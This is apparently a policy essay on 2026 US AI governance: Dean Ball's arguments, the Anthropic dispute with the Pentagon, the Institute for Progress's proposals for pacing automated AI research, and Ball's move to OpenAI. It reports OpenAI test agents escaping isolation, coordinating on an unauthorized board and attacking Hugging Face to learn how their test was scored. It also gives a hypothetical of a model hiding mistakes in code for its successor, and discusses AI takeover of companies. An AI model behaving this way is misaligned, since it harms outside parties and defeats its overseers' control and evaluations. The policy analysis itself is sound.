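In "Clawed", Ball warns against assuming that democratic control of AI means government control. He expects advanced AI to shape whatever replaces America's failing institutions, so he thinks legal limits on the government's use of AI will be extremely important. He applauds the AI companies for caring about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but dislikes putting limits on them in a defence contract.

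He takes this further in *Before Leviathan Wakes*, which the Foundation for American Innovation published two months later. He thinks the state may not remain a tragic necessity, because AI could one day perform enough of its core functions to make other arrangements possible. If so, a government monopoly on the best models would give officials a powerful tool and also let them decide whether anyone may develop an alternative to the state.

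Market liberals also argue against such a monopoly by drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that useful knowledge is scattered among millions of people, and much of it never reaches a central office. Officials who withdraw a general-purpose model can't know everything its users were doing with it. They see the one flaw reported to them, but not the hospital or small business that depended on the model, so they will tend to restrict too much.

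This helps to explain why Ball objected so strongly to the June executive order, even though testing under it is voluntary. A month earlier, he and Ben Buchanan had called for compulsory audits of frontier AI. An audit required by statute puts a heavier duty on companies, but both companies and voters know what the duty is and can see whether a rival had to meet the same standard. A secret testing programme closely fits the pattern Ball complains about in "Clawed", in which American government has become informal and ad hoc because Congress rarely passes laws and each president tries to do everything with the powers he already has.

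The California case shows the value of openness. Trump and Hegseth had announced their reasons publicly, and the department had to hand over its thin file, so Lin could find that the government had retaliated. If officials had instead failed Claude on a classified test, Anthropic would have had trouble showing that they had treated it unfairly, and judges who already defer to the government on national security would have had very little to examine.

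### The argument for security control

Many people in government think Ball is worrying about the wrong danger. States have always taken control of powerful weapons, and no country lets a company own missiles and decide when the army may fire them. Frontier models can now help people attack critical infrastructure, and their developers can offer only probabilistic assurances, such as that jailbreaks will probably be rare or that thieves would need a long time to copy the model. Such assurances can't satisfy an official whose job is to prevent a catastrophe. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a Trump-aligned think tank cited Anthropic's own warnings about frontier AI in support of the Pentagon.

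This argument justifies close supervision of the most dangerous models, but not the March designation, which left Anthropic free to build the same models and sell them to almost anyone except the military. Taking Claude away from the military does not address the danger of leaving it in private hands. The export order fits the argument better. But the argument also depends on the state using these capabilities well, and the dispute began when the state refused to promise in a contract that it would not use them for mass surveillance.

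Leicht, in *Locked Down*, agrees with the security hawks that governments will take control of frontier AI, but doesn't share their enthusiasm. He thinks this will happen because the dangers are real and no frightened politician will stay loyal to an abstract ideal of liberty. Governments failed to lock down encryption in the 1990s because it was too easy to copy, but AI needs huge data centres, advanced chips and heavy investment, all of which they can control. Their control could also last, because officials could use the best AI to monitor everyone else's chips and software. Samuel Hammond gave a similar warning in a 2023 essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, writing that an "all-seeing Leviathan" might monopolize AI in stronger states.

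Leicht calls his attitude "optimistic fatalism". He expects the government to take control of AI, and he wants that control divided between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the president and Congress, and between the government and outside bodies. This is more realistic than hoping that the government will leave AI alone, and it doesn't depend on the virtue of any one official. But Anthropic's case shows that divided power can fail too, because it helps only if the people who share the power are willing to say no to each other. Congress had required the department to give a supplier notice and a chance to respond, and had let the courts review its decision. Hegseth skipped the notice, and two judges called that harmless.

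### Building restraint into the models

The libertarian magazine Reason trusts neither the government nor the companies. It agrees that Anthropic was right to raise the alarm but thinks regulation is too slow and government control is dangerous. It draws instead on the cypherpunks, activists who have argued for decades that people should protect their privacy with encryption rather than rely on official promises. Edward Snowden, who exposed mass surveillance by the National Security Agency, says designers should make sure there is never "a head that the state can point a gun at". Reason wants developers to train models to respect liberty, so that a model would refuse to spy on innocent people whoever gave the order.

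Anthropic couldn't enforce its terms, and the proposal addresses that weakness. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon is weaker still because, as Reason points out, it permits "all lawful purposes" and rules out autonomous weapons only where law or policy already requires human control.

A model's values are much less secure than encryption. A government can't decrypt a well-protected message just by owning the computer it is on, but anyone with a model's weights can retrain the model to change its values. Leicht makes this point about open models, whose safeguards users can remove by retraining. A government that dislikes one company's ethical limits can also buy from another, as Hegseth reminded Amodei.

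Reason's proposal might have weakened Anthropic's legal position. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* says the judges accepted that Claude's training could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model after delivery. Under that ruling, a model trained to refuse unlawful orders would give the government a stronger reason to exclude its maker, because the model would actually refuse. The plan may still be worth adopting, but companies that adopt it should expect to lose military customers.

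### What this means for state capacity

The export order weakens the case for giving officials knowledge instead of a veto, because a government with broad emergency powers can use almost any finding as grounds to block a model. By Anthropic's account, officials had learned of one narrow jailbreak and used that knowledge, together with an export law, to remove a model from the market. They did this without any licensing power over AI.

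Defenders of state capacity can answer that all this was incompetence. The officials behind the designation wrote their reasons after acting, gave up their main technical claim and kept using the product they had called a threat. More expert officials might have told Hegseth that his back-door theory was wrong, but they might also have written him a better memorandum to justify the designation. Expertise would have prevented an honest mistake, but Lin found that the government instead wanted to make an example of a critic.

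The March designation, at least, is better seen as evidence against broad powers that one official can use on the basis of distrust. It didn't rest on a test, so it is no argument against testing offices.

### Whether the proposed limits would have helped

Published standards would have helped most in June. If the government had said in advance what kind of jailbreak justifies a recall, Anthropic could have shown that Fable met the standard, or officials could have shown how it failed. Such standards would have made little difference in March, because Hegseth had already published one in January, when he told the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He could have enforced it by ending Anthropic's contract, but he chose a punishment that went beyond the contract.

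Civilian testing might also have prevented the export order, if CAISI had compared the reported jailbreak with what other models could do and someone with authority had acted on the results. American officials had already helped to test Fable's safeguards before its release, and CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which ended the order eighteen days later. An office that publishes its findings would be harder to ignore, since customers and members of Congress could ask why the government had acted against its own experts' advice.

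Courts protected Anthropic from the wider ban, but slowly. Lin's first ruling came 17 days after the company sued. That is quick for a federal court, but a similar wait would have lasted nearly as long as the export order did. The D.C. Circuit was unwilling to interfere during a war. Judges would probably be more useful if Congress gave them a clearer law to apply. Congress could amend the 2018 act to explicitly require evidence of hostile intent, which Henderson thinks the act already requires. Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* goes further and supports repealing the supply-chain-risk power altogether, even though that power is useful against companies like Huawei. Either change would have stopped the designation, but Hegseth could still have tried the Defense Production Act.

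Wide diffusion has mixed effects. No order could have recalled Fable if people had already downloaded it, and customers who can choose among several good models are harmed less when one becomes unavailable. But Hegseth was able to threaten Anthropic partly because he had other vendors. Open models would also have made mass surveillance easier, since an agency can run one on its own computers without anyone's permission. If Leicht is right, no government will allow the open release of a model it considers as dangerous as Mythos.

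In its statement on the export order, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a law could require officials to give written reasons, set a deadline for their decision and let the company appeal quickly. It would also come close to the licensing that Ball and his allies have opposed since SB 1047. They can fairly reply that a formal veto would attract interest groups that want to slow AI down, and that the government would still have its old emergency powers. But they can no longer assume that the government has no veto without a licensing law, because in June 2026 it had one and did not have to publish any rules for using it.

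## The Institute for Progress's 23 recommendations on automated AI research

The government improvised its export order of June 2026 without having published a standard for what makes a model too dangerous. The Institute for Progress fears that the government will improvise on a much larger scale if AI systems take over most of the work of building better AI systems. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), published on 6 August, proposes 23 steps to take before that happens.

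The institute is a think tank in the abundance movement. Tim Fist, its director of emerging technology policy, told a House subcommittee in 2025 that it was a nonpartisan non-profit dedicated to speeding up scientific progress. It advises the National Science Foundation on how to award grants and campaigns for faster permits for power lines and data centres. It has also published the Launch Sequence, a collection of projects for using AI in science and security. *Preparing for Launch*, by Fist, Burga and Hwang, introduces the collection. People with these aims would normally want AI research to go as fast as possible.

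### The break-in and the letter

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seemed mainly aimed at working out how the test was scored. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI realized only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

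Later that month, more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it through their official accounts.

The letter gives no detailed reasons, so Fist and colleagues divide it into three claims and examine each. The first is that companies are close to fully automating AI research and development, meaning AI systems would run the whole process. The second is that this would be dangerous, and the third is that having the option to slow it down is a good response.

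### What they know and don't know

AI research takes engineering skill and what researchers call taste, the ability to choose experiments worth trying. There is better evidence on AI's engineering skill than on its taste. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Fist and colleagues say that this horizon doubles about every seven months. That is probably too slow, because the METR page they cite, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), puts the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. For cyber capabilities, they give a doubling time of about five months, citing the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026).

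The evidence on taste is thinner. In one Anthropic experiment, AI models and two human researchers had five to seven days to propose and test ideas about an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97 percent and the people by 23 percent, but two people are a very small comparison group, and Anthropic was testing its own product. In a simple METR forecast, AI does more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028.

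Nobody knows how much faster AI would then improve. Anthropic's tests suggest that its Mythos models started a steeper trend, but as of August the independent research group Epoch AI saw no recent acceleration. Automated researchers would still need scarce computing power to run experiments, and discoveries may get harder to find. Models trained on problems with checkable answers, like those in mathematics, may improve less at messier work. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the same disagreement. Some observers see the start of the "intelligence explosion" that the computer scientist I. J. Good predicted in 1964, and others see people using better tools.

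If progress does speed up, Fist and colleagues see three main dangers. Attackers could gain new abilities before defences exist, especially in biology, where AI can already design working viral genomes. Companies could lose control of models that improve faster than the systems for monitoring them. A company could also keep its best models to itself and gain great power over everyone else. As a precedent, they cite the Dutch East India Company, which obtained a monopoly on nutmeg by killing, enslaving or expelling most of the people of the Banda Islands. They admit that existing evidence can't show how likely any of this is.

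They also worry that if the dangers became obvious and nobody had a plan, Congress might adopt something like the ban on AI data centres that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed. A ban would slow dangerous research but also take computing power away from medicine and other uses. Even a market liberal who thinks the danger is small has good reason to prepare, because frightened legislators are more likely to choose a narrow measure if someone has already written one.

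### Five tests for a measure

In Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, the authors say they aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its costs. They therefore look for "low-regret" measures, which would do little harm if the danger never came. Each measure should:

1. target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm;
2. slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and preferably speed it up;
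3. cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research and its risks prove unlikely;
4. avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies and countries;
5. avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that somebody is likely to misuse, for instance to concentrate power in a few companies.

Much of the programme has little to do with automated research because of the third test. Ball had used a similar test when he told Wiblin that he preferred measures that would help regardless of how future AI systems learned.

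### Seven areas of policy

The 23 recommendations fall into seven areas. The table gives one from each.

| Area | Measure | Who would act | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Report on risks from models used inside companies | Congress | No estimate |
| State capacity | Expand CAISI, the federal testing office | Congress | At least $84 million a year |
| Risk management | Write guidelines that define danger thresholds | CAISI | No separate estimate |
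| Verification | Hold a contest in cheating on mock agreements | CAISI, companies and philanthropists | No total; a good test cluster might cost tens of millions |
| Resilience | Build an early-warning system for pathogens | Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | $80 million a year |
| The American lead | Build a data centre that spies can't rob | Defence and intelligence agencies, CAISI and research centres | $37–50 million for a prototype, $277–345 million at larger scale |
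| Diplomacy | Discuss guidelines and verification with China | The US government | No estimate |

The transparency measure addresses companies' use of unreleased models for automated research. Fist and colleagues point to the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July 2026. Under the bill, a developer's public safety framework would have to explain how the company reviews risks before using a model internally. The developer would also have to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of those risks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. According to Fist and colleagues, neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face attack. They also want a law requiring companies to publish the documents that describe how their models should behave, as Ball and Kokotajlo suggested in 2024.

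An expanded CAISI would have 184 employees, some of whom would work inside AI companies to learn about their main research projects and how they use models internally. It would have a direct line to a senior official in the White House or the cabinet. It could also sign contracts with the companies, for example to pay for their alignment teams' computing power.

CAISI's guidelines would describe which results should trigger a response, how closely people should supervise automated research, and how a company should divide its resources between capability and safety. Fist and colleagues give examples of thresholds without endorsing them, such as an AI system finding an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption, or designing an effective biological weapon that someone could make with cheap commercial equipment. The guidelines would be voluntary. Fist and colleagues mainly want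 officials and companies to have thought about the problem together.

Verification matters because a company or country has little reason to slow down if it can't tell whether its rivals are doing the same. Today a government could check on another only by intrusive means such as large-scale inspections. In the future, a meter on a data centre's power supply might be enough. Training a model tends to produce large, synchronized peaks in power use, while running a finished model uses less power, and uses it more evenly. But an operator trying to cheat might be able to make one look like the other.

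In the proposed contest, AI companies or national AI institutes would each get a small computing cluster and agree to mock rules, such as a ban on training. A team could win a prize by breaking the rules without getting caught, or by proving that another team had broken them. One large server system can cost more than $3 million, so companies would lend hardware and philanthropists might pay for the rest. The field needs more people as well as more money, since by some optimistic counts barely 50 people in the world work on it.

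The pathogen system would sequence genetic material in wastewater and in samples from travellers and clinics. Unlike a conventional test for a particular virus, sequencing can also detect one that nobody has seen before.

The secure data centre would protect model weights from foreign governments, which could otherwise erase an American lead at once by stealing them. The research organization RAND supplied the cost estimates and thinks proven hardware is enough to build such a centre. Officials could also test dangerous models there with less risk of another escape. The same area of the programme includes the institute's usual causes, such as faster grid connections. It also proposes special industrial zones for data centres, which towns could choose to join in return for legally guaranteed benefits.

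Finally, American diplomats would try to agree with China on guidelines for automated research and on verification methods both countries might accept. Companies from both countries had already signed voluntary safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

### The tests applied to two measures

The pathogen system passes easily. It meets the first two tests because it restricts no AI development, the third because it would be useful against natural epidemics even if AI never helped anyone make a weapon, and the fourth because it puts no burden on cautious companies. The fifth is slightly harder to meet because samples from travellers and patients contain human DNA, but rules about storing and deleting data could deal with that. However, early warning only limits the damage after a pathogen has started to spread, and it has no effect on what happens inside an AI company.

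Expanding CAISI is a harder case. It meets the first test fairly well, because CAISI would place staff in only a few frontier companies. It meets the second as long as companies can release models without CAISI's permission. It also meets the third, because the government needs people who can test models for cyber and biological risks whether or not AI automates research.

The result of the fourth test depends on details such as whether companies can refuse to admit CAISI's staff. If they can, a cautious company that lets the staff in will reveal its problems, while a secretive rival will seem to have none. Requiring every large developer to admit them would be fairer but more coercive.

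The fifth test is the most doubtful. Fist and colleagues want CAISI to advise the government on export controls for AI products, the power officials used against Fable in June. But their recommendation doesn't require CAISI to publish its methods and findings.

### How pacing would work

Fist and colleagues do not recommend slowing anything down yet. They want the government to define the dangerous kinds of automated research in advance, in case slowing down becomes necessary. If a company then crossed a threshold, the government would consider giving it incentives to move researchers and computing power to other work. Some would go to spreading AI, by serving more customers or building applied tools like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. The rest would go to making models safer or society harder to damage.

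In an invented example, a company uses 50,000 of its 100,000 chips for automated research, 40,000 to serve customers and 10,000 for safety. After it crosses a threshold, it cuts research to 20,000 chips and raises customer use to 55,000 and safety to 25,000. It still uses every chip, and more people can use its existing models, but its next model takes longer. Fist and colleagues think AI could still improve much faster under such a policy than it does today, as long as jumps as large as Mythos didn't come every day.

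A sceptic who thinks automated research will never produce such jumps will find this more attractive than a pause, because he can agree to a threshold he doesn't expect anyone to reach. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion gets a plan for it.

The incentives are the vaguest part of the plan. CAISI could subsidize safety research, but its annual budget of $84 million would buy only 28 of those $3 million server systems. A company that expects to overtake its rivals within weeks won't give up that chance for a small subsidy. A heavy fine might persuade it, but then the government would be regulating research by threat, and the fifth test is supposed to prevent new powers that officials could misuse. The paper needs to specify how strong the incentives would be before anyone can judge whether the plan is still light.

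### Ball's narrower response

Six months earlier, Ball (2026) had considered automated research in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*. The essay imagines a laboratory with 1,000 technical staff, of whom 800 look for small efficiency gains and 200 explore new approaches. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had said that efficiency gains let the same computing power produce a model about four times better each year, which Ball describes as a 400 percent improvement. If ten times as many researchers made ten times as much progress, the figure would be 4,000 percent, but Ball thinks this unlikely. People may already be finding most of the gains worth having, so the rate might only double to 800 percent, or rise by a fifth to 480 percent. The 200 staff exploring new approaches would also benefit, but automated researchers can't easily collect the physical-world data that some of those approaches need.

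The next week, Ball argued in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026) that even the modest outcomes were important enough for government to act. He still opposed safety standards for frontier models at that time, because he thought officials would design them badly and probably make AI less safe. He wanted private experts to check whether laboratories followed their own safety plans, perhaps at an insurer's demand. They would also tell the government how automated research was affecting jobs, competition and national security. He estimated that financial audits cost public companies less than 0.1 percent of revenue on average, so such checks need not be expensive.

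Ball would therefore put more of the expertise in private bodies, and less in the state, than Fist and colleagues would. The two plans can work together. A private auditor could report that a company had crossed a threshold, but it couldn't negotiate with China or coordinate several government agencies.

In a comment on Ball's essay, a member of Kokotajlo's research group, the AI Futures Project, estimated that current AI systems speed up AI research by less than 50 percent overall, and expected a dramatic acceleration only around the time of full automation. If this is right, a few uneventful years of partial automation would be poor evidence that further automation will be safe.

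Companies that agree to slow down together may break antitrust law, since cartels also agree to limit what they produce. Fist and colleagues barely address this obstacle. In his June interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Ball suggested that the Federal Trade Commission promise, in a published no-action letter, not to treat coordination for specific purposes as cartel behaviour. He was sceptical of a pause himself, but thought companies should decide in advance what would trigger one and what they would do.

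He warned that the letter would need very careful wording. Anthropic had said it would deliberately degrade some of Fable's answers for safety reasons, which he considered a clear violation of consumer protection law. He said it would be wildly anticompetitive if all the leading companies agreed to do this. A narrow letter would still be useful, because the 23 recommendations include antitrust protection for sharing information about threats but not for pacing agreements. It wouldn't rule out antitrust cases, since the Justice Department and private plaintiffs can bring them too.

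### China and the leading companies

Opponents suspect that pacing would protect the companies already ahead. According to a summary by The AI Daily Brief, the technology policy analyst Adam Thierer called it outrageous for leading laboratories to ask government to impose global limits on the whole sector. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026) answers that he signed the letter because he agrees with it, and that he believes the other signatories he knows are sincere. They may well be sincere, but people can sincerely support a rule that also happens to help their employer.

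Fist and colleagues have a better answer, because their thresholds would restrain only the riskiest research, which few small companies can afford. Moving computing power to customers might even help startups that build on the leading models. But the leading companies would advise CAISI on the thresholds. The guidelines are also supposed to include a plan to preserve AI companies' commercial viability, so startups have reason to read that plan before supporting it.

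The other common objection is that China will not slow down. In *FP! Week In Review #43*, the pro-growth writer Pethokoukis (2026) named competition with China among his reasons for doubting that government would do much to delay AI, although he now thought fear of self-improving AI might cause a slowdown. Fist and colleagues put the American lead at about eight months and want to lengthen it first. American companies have about ten times as much computing power as Chinese ones. The advantage in chip production is far greater, but China buys some American chips legally, smuggles others and rents more through cloud services. The White House says that Kimi K3, the best Chinese model at the time, was trained on Nvidia chips in Thailand.

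The programme would close these gaps and make it harder to train one model on another's answers, a practice known as distillation. The authors say that in the best case the lead might grow to more than two years, which is optimistic even on their own figures. Eight months plus the seven they expect from stopping distillation makes fifteen, so chip controls would have to add at least nine more, and they expect only "several". The estimate for distillation also comes from American industry, which has an interest in a high figure.

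Fist and Khan made a shorter version of the case in *Should we pace AI self-improvement?*, published on the economist Noah Smith's blog, Noahpinion. A reader there objected that extending America's lead over China seems to require more of the research that pacing is meant to restrain. This is a problem for new power plants and data centres, but largely not for chip controls, which slow China down without speeding America up. A longer lead also makes people safer only if someone uses the extra time to work on safety, and none of the 23 measures requires a company to do that. Rivals can cooperate, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they verified nuclear agreements during the Cold War, but asking China to cooperate while denying it chips gives Chinese officials a reason to doubt American motives.

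### Thresholds that come too late

Many safety advocates think the letter asked for too little. The AI Daily Brief reports that Nate Soares, a prominent advocate of halting the development of superintelligence, accused it of soft-pedalling. On the podcast NonZero (2026), host Robert Wright and Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a pause, discussed whether self-improvement was the right red line.

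The attack on Hugging Face shows why Fist and colleagues might be right to worry. OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to find out that its own agents were probably responsible. If large jumps in capability came every week, as Fist and colleagues think possible, a similar delay would let a company reach the next jump before anyone had responded to the last. Some of their possible thresholds also depend on an incident having already done a certain amount of harm, so they can't prevent the first disaster, though they may prevent a second.

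A threshold based on how fast models improve could give an earlier warning, but it would need figures that the programme lets companies withhold, such as how much of their research AI does and how quickly their internal models are advancing. Fist and colleagues want legal disclosure only for risk management and other safety matters, because they think voluntary norms can cover the rest. Voluntary norms are the wrong way to get these figures. Requiring companies to report a few of them confidentially to CAISI would fit the first and third tests, and the thresholds will hardly work without this requirement.

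The authors admit that they don't know how long policymakers would have. They also want to invest in resilience because it would raise the level of danger at which pacing becomes necessary. For example, if most software had already been patched, a model that was better at hacking would be less dangerous. Resilience helps much less against biological attacks than against cyberattacks, because they think attackers have a large advantage in biology.

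### How narrow measures add up

A public-choice critic would ask how officials could misuse these measures in ten years. Fist and colleagues try to limit that danger by making CAISI's guidelines voluntary and favouring verification methods that reveal as little as possible. But Ball argued in opposing SB 1047 that official guidelines tend to become rules in practice, and a company that ignored CAISI's advice would find it harder to defend itself in court after an accident.

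The verification technology is more worrying. One of the mock agreements in the proposed contest would forbid using a model for questions about making viruses more dangerous. Very few people would object to that rule, but equipment that can detect forbidden questions about virology could presumably be adapted to detect political ones.

Other recommendations would give the government a registry of AI chips and require the chips to report their location. Intelligence agencies would help companies improve their internal monitoring and physical surveillance to catch spies. In an emergency, companies could move their most sensitive models to the secure government data centre. Each measure has a good purpose, but together they would make it much easier for a government to find, watch and take over the country's AI computing power, which is roughly the future Leicht predicts. The five tests don't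 reveal this because they are applied to each measure separately. Congress could reduce the risk by limiting in law what each agency may do with the information and by making the powers expire every few years unless Congress renews them.

In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi defends the letter against people who fear giving anyone such control. He argues that anyone who expects truly fast AI progress has to accept that some group will deliberately choose a path through it, and that the dangers of this are a reason to design the arrangement well. The point is fair, but it supports designing the limits now more than it supports building the tools first.

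### Since August

Within days, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, welcomed the programme in *Import AI 468* (2026), writing that it would give countries, especially the United States, more options. One of the recommendations soon had a partial counterpart in policy. On 25 September, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the American government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue with China, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two governments had already planned talks when the programme came out, so this doesn't show that the institute influenced them. CAISI also appears to have gained an informal line to the White House.

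*Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who believed that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies shared a safety standard. On 12 September, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to ANI, he asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The evaluators would do some of the work the institute wants CAISI's staff to do, but they would not answer to the government.

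OpenAI had already slowed down by then. It paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). In September it again stopped training its latest models, and said it would resume when it was confident it had added enough safeguards (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, 2026). Both pauses followed incidents, and OpenAI decided for itself how long to pause. With a published threshold, outsiders could have judged whether it stopped soon enough and whether it was safe to start again.

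## Dean Ball's move to OpenAI and the case for governance inside AI companies

By the time of these pauses, Dean Ball was working at OpenAI, which he had joined on 6 July 2026 as head of a new team called Strategic Futures. He had argued since early 2024 against giving officials power over frontier AI. He took the job because he had come to think that AI companies would themselves make many of the most important decisions about the safety of frontier AI.

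### Three ideas and a new team

In June, Ball explained the move in Hyperdimensional's *That Untravell'd World*. He writes that three intuitions had guided his newsletter:

- Frontier AI companies are a new kind of institution, and they will need new arrangements with the rest of society.
- Advanced AI will be a tool for governing, so it will make new kinds of governance possible as well as needing some regulation itself.
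- The companies will shape, and sometimes make, some of the most important decisions about governing frontier AI, "almost by necessity".

Ball found these ideas "hopelessly abstract" while he was outside an AI lab. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the White House had not been an especially fruitful place to think about them either.

On the podcast, Ball compared AI companies to the early financial sector in the Dutch Republic and Britain. People who traded options needed common rules before they could trust each other, but no securities regulator existed to write them. He expects AI companies and private auditors to develop similar rules, because he thinks government won't have the expertise to catch up.

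The comparison is helpful but leaves out an important difference. An options trader loses money if the other side cheats, so he has a reason to insist on good rules. Most people an escaped AI model might hurt have no dealings with the company that built it, so they can't refuse to trade until its rules improve.

Strategic Futures is a small team that reports to Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. It covers catastrophic risk, self-improving AI, AI's effect on jobs, and relations between AI labs, governments and society. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) mentions both public policy and internal governance. The team can therefore propose a law to Congress and help decide how OpenAI's staff may use a new model. Ball wants the team to look six to twelve months ahead, and expects to spend much of his time with technical staff. A separate department, Global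 Affairs, does the lobbying.

### Why rules about release come too late

A company can use a model for a long time before releasing it. Its engineers can have the model write code, run experiments and help build its successor. Ball mentions regulatory risk, security and a shortage of computing power as reasons the company may keep the model to itself for a while. If the law requires a test only at release, all of this internal use happens before the test.

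Suppose a company starts using Model A internally in January and releases it in June, after an outside test. In the meantime, A writes much of the code for Model B. If the test shows that A sometimes hides its mistakes, the company can hold A back, but B's code may already contain five months of hidden mistakes. The most important decision was to let A work on B in January, and the outside testers had no part in it.

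Real delays can be nearly as long. Ball says Anthropic had early versions of Mythos in January 2026. *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI* (Page, 2026) reports that the company first gave the model to a limited number of other companies in April. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were also running in an internal test, so a rule about public release would not have applied to their actions.

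In June, Ball said that all the regulations governments think about take effect at public release. He overstated this, because California's SB 53 already covered risks from internal use. But he is roughly right that the rules do little before release, because a company writes its own quarterly summaries for the state and could start using a model internally and release it between two of them.

Lawmakers could instead require permission before a company uses a model internally. This would be much more intrusive than licensing releases. A laboratory may test many versions of a model and change them often, so an official would have to approve ordinary research decisions all year round. Ball thinks the companies will have to use their own judgment "until we have a robust system of supervision and auditing or independent verification", so he accepts that outsiders should eventually check internal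 use.

### What he asks of companies and governments

Ball wants AI companies to plan for self-improving AI before they know how fast it will improve. He expects gradual progress, but thinks that even a 10 or 20 percent chance of a sudden leap justifies planning now. He wants the plans to include when a company would go to the government. He also says that AI companies will sometimes have to act against their own interests, at least as economics textbooks define them.

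Ball had already asked the government for compulsory audits and an antitrust no-action letter. In September he went further and called for an end to the AI "race" in a post reported in Exame's *'É hora de encerrar a corrida da IA', diz executivo da OpenAI* (2026). He wrote that human experts either couldn't or soon wouldn't be able to give robust guarantees that frontier systems won't do dangerous and unpredictable things. He thought it would be madness to race towards that, and asked whether he should envy another country for building machines faster when it couldn't control them either.

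Ball wanted governments to act as partners and concentrate on alignment, interpretability, security and monitoring. He also wanted more diplomacy, because one country's recklessness would harm the others. This differed considerably from 2025, when talk of winning the race united the coalition behind the Action Plan he helped write.

Ball's division of labour makes sense as far as knowledge goes. A company knows what its models are doing from day to day, while only a government can negotiate with China. But he doesn't say who should overrule a company that misjudges its own model. An auditor can report the mistake, and a government that is only a partner can advise. Unless the law gives one of them more power, the company still makes the final decision.

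### The silent consensus

Ball's team started a blog in August with *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026), in which he calls concentration of power the largest and most serious risk in the long run. Rulers have always needed the cooperation of many people, including soldiers who obeyed, officials who ran the bureaucracy, and workers who paid the taxes that funded both. If machines can fight and do the paperwork, and most revenue comes from data centres, a government will have much less need to bargain with its citizens. Ball thinks people could lose their power this way even if they kept the right to vote.

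He does not think everyone should have unrestricted access to the most powerful AI, because any malicious person could then harm thousands of others. Like James Madison, he wants powerful bodies to check each other. He also wants people to be able to trace an AI system's high-stakes actions to a responsible person or organization, with strong protections for privacy. He thinks only "a small but serious category of risks" requires collective action, which should be as narrow and modest as possible.

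Ball applied the same worry to business in a lecture at Harvard on 22 October, which OpenAI published on 18 November as *The Silent Consensus*. He imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts, allocate capital and manufacture goods better than people can, even people who use AI. A human manager who insists on approving decisions would only slow the company down, so its owners have a strong incentive to let the machines run it. If this happened throughout the economy, the market might come to serve the demands of machines at least as much as those of people.

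Ball says nobody knows what would follow. The machines might be kind to people and share their wealth, a few people might hold extraordinary power over everyone else, or nobody might have much power. In all of these futures, people no longer direct world affairs. The silent consensus is the assumption that history is going this way, which Ball thinks is common in the AI industry. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people hold this assumption because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think the outcome is good.

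He answers the claim of inevitability by arguing that AI has displaced people more slowly than people who believe that claim would have expected. If someone had described today's AI to them five or ten years ago, they would probably have predicted much higher unemployment. This is a good reason to distrust their timing, but it is weaker evidence about the company in his own example, where the pressure to remove people begins only once the AI works better without them.

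Ball conceded that he might be wrong. If autonomous companies start to beat human ones, he said, "many foundational tenets of liberalism may well have to go out the window".

The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the "Human Chauvinism" Trap of AI*, which is unfriendly to Ball, gives the fullest account of his proposed solution. It says he wants people to stop creating the kinds of AI system that could take over from them. Industry and government would agree on limits, and companies would get incentives to respect them. He fears that prohibition would drive the work underground, as happened in the war on drugs. The essay adds that he would restrict information about AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalize the industry. The Crimson reports his remark about liberal tenets as a concession about what might happen if he was wrong, so he may have meant these measures only as a last resort.

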